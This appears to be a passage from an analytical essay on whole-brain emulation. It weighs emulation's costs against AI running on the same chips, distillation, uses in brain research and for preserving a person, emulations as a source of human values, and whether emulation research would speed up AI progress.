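| 20,000 chips at 1% of peak speed | $440,000 |
| 20,000 chips, real time, after 20 years of prices halving every two years | About $40 |
| Skilled human worker | $200 |

The comparison with human wages weighs heavily against emulation at today's chip prices, but it is a poor guide to a time when an emulation might exist and chips would be cheaper. The comparison with AI is more likely to hold, because AI would run on the same chips. The memo estimates that one copy of a leading model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. If future models needed 100 chips each, those for one emulation could still run 200 copies. Each copy can also answer many people at once.

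The memo's comparison of the cost of writing a document also isn't like for like. It counts only the model's final text, leaving out the reading, discarded drafts and checking, and it assumes that the model's document is as good. A 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents, whereas an emulation might need several hours at $40,000 an hour, making it roughly a million times as expensive. By the same method, a person who took three hours at $200 an hour would cost about 7,000 to 20,000 times as much as the tokens, yet companies still pay people to write documents.

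The supply of chips would also be a problem, at least at first. The AI 2027 forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together, those chips could run 2,000 emulations, which would do the work of at most 10,000 people.

Hanson argues in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that emulations could find work even after AI had taken over many jobs. He thinks no single team will ever invent general AI, so there would still be plenty of tasks for emulations. He says his scenario would matter even if emulations earned only 10% of the world's income. But emulations would have to do those tasks more cheaply than people and better than AI.

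### Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation

Engineers could make an emulation much cheaper through distillation, which means training a smaller network (the "student") to give the same outputs. If the student needed $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for matching a brain, its arithmetic would take about two H100s, at $4 an hour. Its memory could require many more chips, but many copies of the student could share them.

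The cost of training the student depends on what it can learn from. A person's speech and movement carry perhaps 10 to 40 bits of information a second, according to an estimate Carlsmith collected from Meister, so an hour of behaviour has at most 144,000 bits. If a simulated hour costs $8,000 to $40,000, a dollar buys about 1 to 18 bits. The activity inside the emulation is a far richer source, with tens of billions of spikes every second. But to use it, engineers would have to divide the brain into parts that a student could learn separately, and nobody knows whether the brain can be divided that way.

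Imitating the next few seconds of someone's behaviour might be affordable. Imitating how their beliefs and skills change over a year would be much harder, because the student would need examples of such changes. One simulated year costs $70 million to $350 million and takes ten weeks at five times real-time speed. A hundred examples would cost $7 billion to $35 billion, and producing them would put an emulated person through a hundred years of experience just to generate training data.

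AI companies already do something similar to distilling an emulation, for much less money, by training models on what living people write. A distilled emulation would have to offer something those writings don't. It would also no longer be an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, since its internal workings needn't resemble the brain's. That wouldn't matter for office work, but it would make the distilled emulation nearly useless for studying how brains work.

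### If language models stall

The case against emulated workers depends on how capable the AI competing with them becomes, and some prominent researchers think language models will fall short of human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks, calls them "not a viable path" to it in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra amounts to general intelligence.

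Recent AI results make a complete stall in progress look less likely than it did a few years ago, but they don't refute either man. Language models still need far more text than a child does, and their parameters usually stay fixed during use. If these weaknesses lasted, the brain would be the only known system without them.

That would be a reason to study the brain, but not necessarily to copy it. LeCun himself proposes another designed system, which would learn to predict how the physical world behaves. Emulation would become necessary only if every other design failed as well, and it would arrive decades after it was needed.

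Borrowing a few principles from neuroscience would be quicker, if it had the right ones. The memo's appendices list 20 major advances in neural networks and rate how much each drew on knowledge of the brain. Only two had a strong connection: the idea of a neural network, and the convolutional networks of 1989, which process an image patch by patch as parts of the visual system do. Five had a weak connection. None of the seven advances from 2015 or later, including the transformer, had any connection.

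These are one language model's rough judgements, and a historian might move several of the entries. The direction of influence is also hard to establish. Richard Sutton published a method for learning from predicted rewards in 1988, and almost a decade later neuroscientists found dopamine signals that matched it, so in that case AI gave neuroscience a theory. Still, the list suggests that AI has needed less and less from brain research. The past may be a poor guide, though, because until recently there was very little detailed brain data to borrow from.

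### Studying and treating the brain

For brain science, an emulation is valuable because it resembles a brain. Schons hopes that emulations will let researchers try some experiments on a computer before they use animals or patients, for example in mental health research. A researcher could change one kind of synapse in an emulation, keep everything else the same and run the same day again, which nobody can do with a living brain. He also hopes to test ideas about how firing neurons relate to personality and consciousness.

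A language model can suggest such experiments and analyse the results, but it has no dopamine receptors for a drug to block. The 2025 survey's minimal emulation doesn't have to include them either. An emulation for testing psychiatric drugs would have to model much more chemistry than one that only reproduces spikes.

Much of the research on disease and consciousness doesn't need a whole brain, and Schons accepts that there are other ways to do it. Whole-brain models would be most useful for conditions that involve many regions, such as epilepsy or depression. In this field, AI is more likely to bring emulation closer than to replace it, because it can help trace neurons, which is one of the most expensive steps.

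### Preserving a particular person

A general-purpose AI cannot replace a particular person's memories, because it can only guess at anything the person never wrote down. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) assume that copying a person's brain will become possible and ask how good the copy would have to be. Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation.

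They define fidelity as how closely the emulation matches the original person, both in behaviour across many skills and in neural activity. Since scanning destroys the brain, the person would have to take the tests used for comparison beforehand. Small errors could matter a great deal. If tracing software missed synapses that stored a memory, the emulation would wake with something like amnesia. Missing just 1% of synapses would mean losing 1.7 trillion of them, and nobody knows how many memories would be lost as a result.

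Accuracy also costs money at every stage. For instance, halving the simulation's time step roughly doubles the computation. Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer versions of different quality, so rich customers might get better minds than poor ones. They recommend legal standards with a minimum set of tests, though they think competition could lower prices.

These customers might have to wait longest, because the generic minds that Schons expects first would be no use to somebody who wanted to survive. Even a perfect copy would leave open whether the original person had survived or only had a very accurate successor, and better AI can't settle that question.

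### Emulations as a source of human values

Some people want emulations because a copied human would start out with human values, while a designed AI might not. Trusted people could be copied to supervise AI, or engineers could enhance an emulation until it became a superintelligence that still cared about people. A more modest idea is to study an emulation's values and use the results to train other AI. Schons took up emulation research largely for reasons like these, but he has become less sure of them because AI is developing so fast.

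The memo raises several objections. A small chemical change can alter someone's personality, as antidepressants and lack of sleep show, so a slightly wrong emulation might behave as if drunk or insane. Making it much more intelligent would be a far bigger change. People who want to know what humans value can also ask them, without destroying anyone's brain. The last objection is that researchers can see more of what happens inside language models than inside people. That is true of living people, but an engineer could also read every number in an emulation. The difference is that researchers have had more practice interpreting language models.

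Timing is the biggest obstacle. Even if a superintelligent AI solved every intellectual problem in emulation, cultured neurons would still need one to three months to mature for experiments, and technicians would have to prepare the tissue and test the method on mice. According to the memo, this would take at least six months and probably more than a year. By then, people would have made the decisions about AI that the emulation was supposed to help with, unless they had agreed to pause.

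Spending money on emulation now would do little to change that. Suppose a pause has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, an emulation takes $T = 12$ months to build, and an extra $100 million spent beforehand saves $\Delta = 0.3$ months. The money makes a difference only if the pause collapses during the time saved, and the chance of that is about

$$h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT} \leq \frac{\Delta}{eT} = \frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\%$$

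The saving of 0.3 months is a guess. But even a saving of three months would make a difference less than 10% of the time.

Bostrom viewed emulation more favourably, with conditions. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another summary from the same reading group, he thought emulation would probably make the first transition to machine intelligence safer, but a second transition, from emulations to designed AI, might follow and cancel the benefit. He thought the case for promoting emulation was better for someone who expected the two technologies to arrive close together, which no longer seems likely.

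### Would emulation research speed up AI?

Some people who fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity think emulation research would do more harm than good. They accept that a faithful human emulation could be very valuable, but researchers would have to build partial emulations first, perhaps of a mouse's cortex or of how neurons learn. An AI company could take such a model, enlarge it and train it for its own purposes. On this view, a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would be harmful, and most projects would end in that range.

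Machine learning makes this worry more serious. Where measurements are missing, modellers can train the model until it performs well. This rewards ability, and many arrangements that work well won't be the human one, so the model could become more capable without becoming more human. Some companies also want the brain's methods for their own sake. One of them, Flourish, reportedly has $500 million and hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm".

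Steven Byrnes, who won a prize for criticising Cannell's essay on brain efficiency, agrees about projects that aim at a complete human emulation but disagrees about wiring maps. He thinks the cortex learns by much the same method throughout, and that neuroscientists have already published so much about it that a complete map would add little. A map also shows what a brain has learned rather than how it learns.

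Byrnes expects maps to be much more useful for deeper regions, such as the hypothalamus, which contain the circuits for innate drives like loneliness and compassion. He estimates that these regions have a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that researchers characterise about ten a year, so the work would take centuries at the present rate. A map would help them choose which groups to study first. He hopes the results will show how to give an AI motives that make it kind, and thinks they would be little help to anyone who only wanted to make it more capable.

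His opponents reply that a whole-brain map includes the cortex whatever its makers intend, and that funders have a poor record of telling safe research from dangerous research. The memo's appendices give a reason to worry less. They estimate that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI and that $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant spending. Multiplying these gives a speedup in AI progress of about 0.2%, or less than a day per year. The memo gives several inconsistent figures for neuroscience spending, but even the lowest raises the speedup to only about two days per year.

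An average like that can't rule out a rare discovery, which is what the opponents fear. Supporters of emulation sometimes answer that AI companies are advancing quickly without any help from neuroscience, but this weakens their own case. There would be little reason to build a human emulation for its intelligence unless it could do something important that AI can't, and in that case a partial emulation might give AI companies the missing ability.
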